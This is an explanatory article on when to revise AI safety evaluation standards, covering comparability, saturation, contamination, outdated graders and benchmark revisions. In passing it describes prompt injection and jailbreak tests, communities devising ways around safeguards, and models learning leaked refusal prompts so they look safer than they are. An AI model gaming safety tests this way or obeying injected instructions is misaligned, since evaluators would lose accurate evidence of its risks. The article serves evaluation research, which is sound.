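# How Often Should AI Safety Evaluation Standards Change? Comparability Against Coverage of New Risks

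## What does it mean to pin a safety evaluation, and why is changing it a dilemma?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or is inclined to. Most of these systems are language models, which take in text and produce text, and increasingly operate other software. Some evaluations measure a capability, such as finding flaws in computer networks. Others measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, how well its safeguards hold against attempts to get round them, or how much further a person gets with the model's help than with an ordinary internet search. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and outside firms run their own.

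An evaluation standard is a documented, shared way of running a safety evaluation. It specifies what evaluators measure, the test items, the procedure, the grading and any pass mark. To pin a standard is to fix it at a named version, so that everyone who uses version 1.2 runs the same test. Pinning preserves comparability, which means that a difference between two scores reflects the models and not the test. But models keep gaining abilities, and a test written for last year's models may include nothing about the new abilities. The test's coverage, the share of currently relevant risks that it tests for, then shrinks even though the test has not changed, so someone has to decide whether and how often to change it.

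### Six layers that can change

A standard has at least six layers, and its maintainers can pin or revise each one separately. The table uses an invented standard for hacking ability, in which a model tries to break into practice servers.

| Layer | What it settles | In the invented standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Which dangers the standard covers | Break-ins to company networks, but not phone fraud |
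| Test items | The tasks or questions themselves | 100 practice servers, each with a planted flaw |
| Protocol | Prompts, tools, attempts allowed, computing budget, settings | One fixed instruction, a command line, three attempts per server |
| Grader | Who or what scores the answers | A script that checks whether the model fetched a hidden file |
| Pass mark | The score at which something follows | Above 20 servers, the developer restricts access |
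| Guidance | How to choose, run and report evaluations | A handbook that recommends repeat runs and margins of error |

A standard can keep its name while its layers change, and changes to different layers affect results differently. If the maintainers raise the number of attempts per server from three to six, scores will probably rise even though the servers are the same. If they raise the pass mark from 20 to 30, scores stay the same but some verdicts flip. New guidance changes nothing until evaluators follow it, and then it may change several layers at once.

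### One dataset, three scores

Naming a dataset pins down little about an evaluation, as a dispute from 2023 shows. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that the MMLU scores for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, were far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper.

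Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts. The team at UC Berkeley that created the test had written one, Stanford had another inside its HELM suite, and the leaderboard relied on the "harness" of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Hugging Face's staff ran eight models through all three. Four of the results:

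| Model | Berkeley original | Stanford HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

All three programs used the same questions and put five worked examples before each one. The prompts differed slightly. For example, the harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in what they counted as an answer. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability. Stanford's program required the model to produce the letter, so a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote" got no credit. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter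 and the sentence.

So the test items stayed the same, but the protocol changed slightly and the grading changed a lot. On the harness, LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower and lost its lead over Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, which barely beat random guessing on the other two programs, scored seven or eight points higher. Because some scores fell and others rose, no simple correction would have made them comparable.

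These are old models, but the problem does not seem to have been limited to one piece of software. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared two common prompt styles on ARC, a set of science questions. Switching styles raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. Averaging over all MMLU questions instead of over the 57 subjects also shifts a score by several points, and developers often don't report which method they used. A year after the leaderboard dispute, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed non-standard prompting by developers as an obstacle to comparing MMLU scores, with a Google blog post about Gemini Ultra as its example. Newer models may well be less sensitive to a stray word in the prompt, but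 a test in which a model operates software for hours has far more settings to vary than a multiple-choice quiz.

Volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU task to match the Berkeley program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. This fixed the ranking, but "MMLU on the harness" now referred to two different tests, one from before the rewrite and one from after. To distinguish such versions, the harness gives each task a version number, which its maintainers raise when a change would make old and new results incomparable. Hugging Face also published the commits for the programs it had compared, which identify the exact saved state of the code.

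Governments' evaluators now recommend much the same. *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, proposes three-part labels such as v1.0.0. The first number rises for a significant redesign, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. These labels record the kind of change the maintainers made but not its effect on scores, which can be large even when the change is minor. The MMLU rewrite could easily have passed for a bug fix, yet it raised a leading model's score by about 15 points. A reader who sees two different version numbers knows not to subtract one score from the other. Working out what a score on the old version corresponds to on the new one, which statisticians call linking, takes a separate study.

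### Two ways to misread a score

Suppose a standard contains 100 requests for help with crimes, and a model refuses 80 of them in March. In June the maintainers install a new grader that counts a vague, useless answer as a refusal. The model gives exactly the same answers and now scores 92. A newspaper reports that the model has become safer, even though only the grader changed.

Now suppose the standard stays the same. The model refuses 80 of the 100 requests in March, and its successor refuses 80 a year later. But the developer has given the successor a web browser and the ability to make payments. It will carry out an entire fraud if the user splits the job into innocent-looking errands, and none of the 100 requests tests for this. The score of 80 is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the successor is no more dangerous than the earlier model, because the test doesn't cover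 the new risk.

The obvious way to avoid each mistake makes the other more likely. An organisation that pins every layer will never mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, but its test becomes more outdated with each generation of models. If it revises the test whenever a new danger appears, the test stays current, but scores from before and after each revision are no longer comparable.

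The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to detect. Anyone who suspects that a revision moved the scores can check by running one model on both versions. But no analysis of the scores can reveal a danger the test leaves out, because the test collected no data on it. People can learn about that danger only from an incident, from researchers probing the model without a script, or from an expert who notices the omission. This is a reason to worry more about stale coverage than an unbroken series of scores would suggest.

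Most published safety tests seem exposed to this dilemma. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each could detect. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new variants of risks that researchers already understand, and two are built to find dangers that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 say which risks they leave out. The count gives a little-used academic benchmark the same weight as one that every developer runs, so it is weak evidence of what the large laboratories test privately. A predefined list of risks makes two scores comparable, so it is not a defect in itself. The lack of stated limits is probably more worrying, because readers of the other 138 benchmarks aren't told where coverage ends and so have no way to notice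 when a new danger falls outside it.

Coverage can also become outdated for reasons other than the risk list. A computing budget that was ample for an older model may stop a newer one partway through a task it could have finished. Fixed test items also become less useful once the leading models all score near the maximum (saturation) or the questions have appeared in their training data (contamination).

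### What has to stay the same

Pinning everything and pinning nothing are both bad options, so the question is which layers must stay fixed for a fair comparison. Official guidance on this is new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released a first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary and its adoption as voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. The trade publication ExecutiveGov listed comparability across models among the draft's principles for designing a protocol. In early December 2026, the NIST AI centre's list of updates still showed no final version. The newest entry was about another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much advanced AI adds to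 what people can do.

The International Network's July guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, divides a test into generation, where the model produces its outputs, and judging, where someone assesses them. Judging should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. How to handle generation depends on the test's purpose. To find out whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another, evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant. To find out the most that a model can do, they may have to fit the prompt to the model, because a low score on an ill-suited prompt is very weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

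Finding that better prompt is part of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model to show the most it can do. Elicitation matters for safety because a criminal who gets a useless answer will try other wordings. It also changes what "the same test" means. If an evaluator spends a week tuning prompts for one model and an afternoon for its rival, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the difference in effort. Once prompts can vary, evaluators have to match the effort spent on each model, which is harder to pin than the text of a prompt.

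The Network recommends that evaluators split the items into separate sets: two to five for getting a feel for the model, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score, so that nobody tunes the prompt to the questions used for scoring. It also recommends that they record each thing they tried, why they tried it, and how it changed the results. Scoring on only part of the items makes the result less precise, at least for small tests. If a standard has 100 items and 25 of them remain for the final score, a result of 50% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect modest differences between two models or between two versions of the test.

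The rule that judging must always stay constant is not absolute. The same document allows evaluators to refine a rubric for open-ended answers after they have seen some early outputs, and tells them to check the grader for bias. If a biased grader never changes, its scores will be comparable but inaccurate. The rule is best read as requiring the same grader within any one comparison. This is fairly easy to arrange because the Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of what each model produced. With those logs, they can run a new grader over last year's answers without running last year's model again. If they add new test items, however, they have to run the old model again, because it never answered them.

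### Why safety is harder to hold still than ability

Both documents mainly cover tests of capabilities. In March 2026, Princeton University researchers commenting on NIST's draft quoted its statement that it focuses on measuring capabilities and asked NIST to widen that focus. The Network's guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, of a model's inclinations or of uplift. So the comparability principle, as written, applies more easily to a question like "how many practice servers can the model break into?" than to "how safe is the model?"

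A more capable model is not necessarily a safer one. Yu and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the far stronger GPT-5. GPT-5 is better on any test of knowledge or coherence, but someone might reasonably judge it less safe because it can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. This need not mean that GPT-5 complies with dangerous requests more often. Imagine two models that each go along with 5 out of 100 such requests, where the older one replies with confident nonsense and the newer one with instructions that work. Both score 95% on the same pinned refusal test, even though the newer model is more dangerous. Grading answers by how much harm they would do could reveal this difference, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguish levels of severity.

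The world around the model shifts as well. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and take prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These rates look similar, but requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the formula gives about 69 failures per million messages for them and about 11 for self-harm. The estimate is rough because it assumes that real users phrase requests much as the test does. Still, it shows that the same score can represent a different amount of danger solely because what people ask for has changed.

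What counts as harm also depends on values and circumstances, unlike the answer to an algebra problem. A working attack on a flaw in widely used software is a serious hazard in the week someone discovers the flaw. A few years later, when nearly everyone has installed the fix, it is suitable for teaching in a classroom. A grader pinned in that first week would keep marking answers that contain the attack as dangerous, and would miss newer hazards. Maintainers will therefore sometimes have to change the grader for a safety test and regrade the stored answers, whereas the grader for an ability test rarely needs to change.

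### The model moves too

Pinning the test is separate from pinning the model under test, and comparing two scores requires knowing which stayed the same. If both did, the second run checks whether the result is reproducible. If only one changed, the difference between the scores measures the effect of that change, whether it was a new model or a revised test. If both changed, the difference has no clear meaning.

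Pinning a model is hard because most evaluators reach models through a company's servers. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may have compressed the model to save money or reduced the amount of text it can take in at once. Providers also change configurations without notice, and outputs vary somewhat even at settings meant to make them repeatable. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, model version and code, and to check early results against published scores before trusting a full run.

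Some models are not available to test. Biderman and colleagues point out that when Meta's researchers introduced LLaMA, they had to copy scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those models' technical reports, because neither model was publicly available. The same problem arises for a safety standard when a developer retires a model. Its old scores remain, but nobody can run it on a new version of the test if that wasn't done while the model was still available.

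## How quickly does a fixed test stop being informative?

A pinned test can decay in at least five ways, and not all of them show up in its scores.

| Form of decay | How it happens | What evaluators can see |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models get nearly every item right | Top scores bunch together within the margin of error |
| Contamination | Test items or close copies enter the training data | Models recite items that nobody showed them, or do much worse on altered items |
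| Shift in the meaning of harm | Language, products and norms change, but the answer key doesn't | Experts who relabel old items disagree with the key |
| New risks | Models gain abilities or tools that no item covers | Nothing in the scores; incidents and open-ended probing reveal them |
| Grader error | Newer models give good or harmful answers that the grader wasn't built to recognise | Experts who reread a sample of answers disagree with the grader, or scores stall well below 100% |

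### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Suppose that a test has 500 items. Model A gets 485 right (97%) and model B gets 490 (98%). If an evaluator treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 500 + 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The gap between the models is also one point. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 31% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that B is better. The test would need roughly 1,900 items before the same gap reached the usual 95% confidence level.

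Evaluators can get a somewhat sharper comparison by going item by item, since both models answered the same questions. In the best case, B's ten mistakes are all among A's fifteen, so the models differ on only five items and B gets all five right. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in sixteen, so even this result is suggestive at most. If the mistakes don't overlap, the item-by-item comparison is no sharper than the original one.

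On a test of refusals or safeguards, a near-perfect score also doesn't show how rare the remaining failures are. A model that passes all 500 items could still fail on as many as 0.6% of similar requests (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 per million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or an email are meant to redirect the model. The defence's success rate rose by less than four points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the share of attacks that got through fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. On a 500-item test, the new rate would amount to about one failure, so any further improvement would be almost impossible to detect.

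### How many tests have saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, most of which test ability rather than safety. It compares them on 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, size, languages and who wrote the items. It calls a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's practical ceiling. If the leading scores are bunched far below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull ahead.

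Their measure compares the best score with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the leading models is small compared with the noise, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers call high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included several benchmark properties. The figure for the youngest group probably matters more for setting a revision schedule, because by this measure about two in five of those tests were highly saturated within two years of release.

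However, the count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The researchers used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Math-500, for example, is a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The square root turns 500 items into about 22, which gives an index of 0.92. With all 500 items, the index would be 0.14, which counts as low. The gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors, so Math-500 looks exhausted either way. The choice matters more for larger tests. On a benchmark with 10,000 items, the best and fifth-best models could be nearly six ordinary standard errors apart, and the benchmark would still count as saturated.

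Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice by repeating the analysis with the full number of items. The benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, and the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable.

The index also measures only how tightly the top scores bunch together, not how close they are to the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, got 0.99 even though its leaders scored about 79%, which is stagnation by the researchers' own definition. The other consistent predictor was test size. Larger tests were less saturated, but that link is partly built into the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. The study also looked at 60 tests of different ages at a single point in time. It didn't follow any test from release until it stopped being informative, so it gives no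 direct estimate of how long that takes.

### Do private or expert-written questions last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence because it includes 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Four is too few to distinguish between privacy having no effect and privacy halving the saturation rate. If privacy had no effect and private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result would not have been statistically significant on a simple count. If privacy halved the rate to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four were saturated.

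Saturation also doesn't measure whether secrecy works. Evaluators keep items secret to prevent contamination, so that a high score reflects ability rather than memory. Even when secrecy has worked, a private test will saturate once models master the task. However, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that access-restricted items may still reach training data indirectly, through pipelines that combine data from many sources or through distillation, where developers train one model on another's outputs.

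The evidence for expert-written questions is slightly better. Benchmarks that experts wrote were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after long exposure. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the researchers treat age as a confounder. Expert-written questions also eventually stop being informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 94% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. The model scored about 69% on the harder second version, compared with 37.6% for its predecessor.

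### Leaked test items

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that test items get into training data: developers copy the test's files from the web, copy blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items, use collections of practice questions that resemble the test, or deliberately include the items to climb a ranking.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an unusually direct way to detect leaked test items. The researchers gave four public base models, the raw models that developers later train into assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. They counted an item as leaked only if it appeared nowhere in the input and the model reproduced it in full, with its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of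 OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
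| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The leader drops to last place. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items without relying on the leak. But the count of leaked items leaves out paraphrased items and any that the model memorised but did not recite. So the corrected scores don't measure ability accurately, but the original ranking is clearly unreliable.

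*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak first because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. If so, maintainers could salvage an old test by keeping only its hardest questions. The evidence that easy items leak first is mixed. ERNIE reproduced 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, but none of HellaSwag or PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Leakage may depend more on how widely people have copied a test than on how hard it is.

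Leaks also seem to affect tests in which models operate software. In one such task, the model must write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden checks require each voice to stay within a certain range. The instructions don't mention the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges. During normal work, it appeared to have information about hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic judge and one attempt per task, but they suggest that a test can go from nearly clean to visibly contaminated within one generation of models.

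When a safety test leaks, the direction of the error depends on the kind of test. If the answers to a dangerous-capability test leak, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the prompts of a refusal test leak, the model can learn to refuse those particular prompts and look safer than it is. Leaked refusal tests are therefore the greater worry. As one precaution, OpenAI takes half of the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) from an attacking program that it never used to generate training data.

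### Outdated answer keys, graders and risk lists

A safety test can become misleading even if no model has seen it and scores are well below the ceiling. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about changes in the meaning of harm. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older set of health misinformation examples would not include. Another, who works on mental health, said he was always catching up with online communities that invent new ways around safeguards. In these examples the harmful material changed, but people's judgement of the same material can also change, such as when a harmless word becomes a slur.

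This kind of decay is hard to measure because experts often disagreed about the original labels. The mental-health researcher needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get psychiatric experts to agree well enough on what was harmful. If a new panel disagrees with an old answer key, the meaning of harm may have shifted, or the difference may come from having different people on the panel.

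Graders also go out of date. SWE-bench Verified uses automated checks to decide whether a model's solutions to 500 programming tasks work. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found many frequently failed tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions. Scores can then stall partly because of the grader, even if the stall looks like a limit on what models can do. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, its predecessor 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 80.0%. In the same month, Anthropic left out the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, because the maintainers hadn't yet dealt with loopholes in its rules that Anthropic had reported with its previous model.

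Safety graders can fail in a similar way when developers change what a good answer looks like. Several of OpenAI's tests now mainly measure whether a response is safe rather than whether the model refused. A grader that checks for refusal wording would misjudge a model that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only five cover problems researchers in other areas have already documented, such as failures on unfamiliar kinds of data and harms that fall mainly on vulnerable groups. The benchmarks also leave weaknesses in how models use tools or carry out many steps in a row largely unexplored. Of the 210, 166 (79%) use a simple pass or fail rate as their main or only measure, and benchmarks typically report it without a margin of error. Readers then can't tell whether the leading models really differ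 or have just saturated the test.

### A simple lifetime estimate

For a test made of tasks of increasing length, maintainers can roughly estimate when models will outgrow it. The length of a task here means how long it takes a skilled person. Suppose that the longest task models can finish doubles in length every D months, and that the longest task in the test is 2^k times that length today. Models then need k doublings to reach it, so

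lifetime ≈ k × D months

Suppose, for illustration, that today's models can finish two-hour tasks, that the length of task they can finish doubles every four months, and that the test's longest task takes 32 hours. Models would reach 32 hours after four doublings, so the test would last about 16 months. If the doubling time were seven months, the test would last about 28 months. At the faster pace, doubling the length of the longest task adds only four months to the test's life, so the maintainers would need a 512-hour task, or about 13 working weeks, to extend it from 16 months to 32.

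Even this estimate probably overstates how long a test stays informative, because a test loses precision well before a model finishes the last task. Suppose the test has 20 tasks at each of five lengths: 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. After three doublings, or 12 months, models can finish the 16-hour tasks, and only the 20 longest tasks still distinguish between them. A score of 50% on those 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

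The weakest assumption is that D stays constant. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can finish, has had to revise its own estimates. New models can also exceed the trend, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Better elicitation can shorten a test's useful life by months. On one automated test of AI research, for example, Opus 4.6 achieved more than twice as much with experimental supporting software as with the standard software. The formula also treats length as the only source of difficulty, although some short tasks are very hard and some long ones are routine. It doesn't account for contamination, and it doesn't apply to refusal tests, which don't have tasks of increasing length.

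### Who keeps safety tests up to date?

Few developers update their benchmarks after publication, if the five whom Li and colleagues interviewed are typical. Only one did so regularly. He considered a prompt valid only until he shared it with anyone, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four hadn't updated theirs and had no plans to, even though they knew about leaks and saturation. They cited the cost and the lack of any reward for the work. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he couldn't find out whether anyone was using it. Another would have needed fresh data that was hard to obtain.

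Li and colleagues also note that the field has no established norms for when to revise, supplement or retire a benchmark. Software developers can mark an old package as deprecated to warn users to stop relying on it, but benchmark developers have no equivalent. Researchers keep citing and reusing datasets long after conditions have changed.

The researchers interviewed only five people between November 2025 and January 2026, and recruited them mainly through their own contacts and social media. The interviews therefore can't establish what share of safety benchmarks goes unmaintained. They are better evidence of why benchmarks go unmaintained. Maintaining a benchmark takes time and earns little academic credit compared with publishing one, and this seems likely to apply widely.

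The developers with industry experience described very different habits inside companies, where evaluators draw on user logs, feedback and adversarial probing, and constantly adapt their tests. For example, in its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It had earlier introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations representative of real use, after its standard tests of harmful content became "relatively saturated".

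This keeps the tests difficult but makes progress harder to judge. OpenAI built the new benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures will have been due to chance, so a new model could score higher than the old ones without being better overall. OpenAI reran some older models to allow comparison, but warned that other scores from earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

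### When models outgrow a dangerous-capability test

Developers often try to rule out a danger by testing a model on tasks easier than the ones they are worried about, such as short research problems in place of a researcher's whole job. If the model fails the easier tasks, it presumably can't do the harder ones. Once it passes them, the test can no longer rule out the danger, even if it still distinguishes one model from another. In the invented example above, a test that rules out a danger as long as models can't finish eight-hour tasks would no longer do so after eight months, half the 16-month estimate.

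In February 2026, Anthropic's policy for catastrophic risks required it to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the level at which its test scores could no longer simply rule this out. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software. The company also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that its safeguards would not depend on such a subjective judgement.

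Anthropic also described all its tests of hacking ability as saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all Cybench tasks when given 30 attempts at each, and 66% of CyberGym tasks on the first attempt. A score of 66% is not saturation as Akhtar and colleagues use the term. But staff had also seen abilities that the tests didn't capture, so the problem was partly coverage. Anthropic planned harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

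Two months later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model saturated many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Anthropic relied instead on trends in performance, which it called very noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from staff, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatically speeding up research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

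These substitutes have the same problems as the tests they replaced. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the trend analysis had few data points because so many benchmarks had saturated. In the staff survey, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall after a follow-up conversation, as they had with the previous release, but didn't hold one this time. The results for the two models, none of 16 and one of 18, therefore probably aren't comparable. Outsiders also can't rerun a survey of a developer's own staff.

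For biological weapons, the substitutes are more substantial. Anthropic had experts compare Mythos Preview with human specialists and ran a trial with biology PhD graduates. It judged that the model would not give strong help with novel weapons, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning. Anthropic reached the same verdict for the later Claude Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment". New automated tests have not appeared as often as new models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, found that the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from the Opus 4.8 release in May 2026.

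Hard enough tests can still give a clear answer, at least for a while. In its *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI ruled out its highest level of hacking risk because the models failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. That conclusion held for one generation of models, until OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

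## What happened when AI benchmarks were revised?

Maintainers usually revise a benchmark because some items are wrong, the items have become too easy, or the benchmark leaves out something that now matters. These revisions harm comparability to different degrees. The table uses the earlier invented example of a hacking standard with 100 practice servers.

| Revision | In the invented standard | What happens to old scores |
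|---|---|---|
| Error fix | The maintainers discover that three servers were impossible to break into, and remove them | Anyone who kept server-by-server results can recalculate old scores on the other 97 |
| Harder items of the same kind | They replace easy servers with better-defended ones | Scores fall by an unknown amount, so old models need a new run, but better hackers should still rank higher |
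| Change in what is measured | They add phone fraud to the total | A model can move up or down the ranking with no change in its hacking ability |

Most real revisions mix these, and maintainers can't always tell in advance which one they are making.

### Two early cases

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of how well models understood English sentences. Within about a year, the best models had passed its estimate of human performance, and several of its creators released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, which kept two of the nine tasks and added six new ones. A strong model built on Google's BERT scored about 71 on SuperGLUE, compared with about 90 for people, so there was room for improvement again. But the two benchmarks' averages covered mostly different tasks, so the difference between them was not meaningful. Models passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE by January 2021, less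 than two years after its release.

The ImageNet case was closer to a controlled experiment. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, and researchers had tuned their models to the same test photographs for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at UC Berkeley built a new test set to find out whether the models were good only at those photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and ran dozens of existing models on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models largely held. A model that was one point ahead on the old photographs was typically slightly more than one point ahead on the new ones.

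So the old ranking was sound, even though the old scores overstated how well models would do on new photographs. Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT later traced most of the fall in scores to a statistical bias in how the Berkeley team had matched the difficulty of the two sets, which left only about 3.6 points unexplained. A careful team trying to copy a test ended up with a noticeably harder one, so maintainers who write new items shouldn't assume that the difficulty has stayed the same.

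### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before developers fixed the problem, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests from the developers' fix check whether the problem is gone and the rest of the software still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some failed because of the computer's setup, and some task descriptions were too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported at the time that GPT-4o, with the best supporting software available, solved 33% of the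 new set, compared with 16% of the original. The model hadn't changed, so a reader who missed the word "Verified" could have mistaken the higher score for a doubling in ability.

SWE-bench Verified was mainly an error fix, and old results remained fairly usable. All 500 of its tasks came from the original SWE-bench, so anyone who had kept a model's task-by-task results could recalculate the model's score on those tasks.

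By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the test's. It picked out the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

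| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checks demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The checks look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Checks cover work that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The human fix solved three problems, and the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, less than three points above the best published result. The audit was also likely to miss tasks with the opposite fault, checks that accept a wrong fix, because models tend to pass them.

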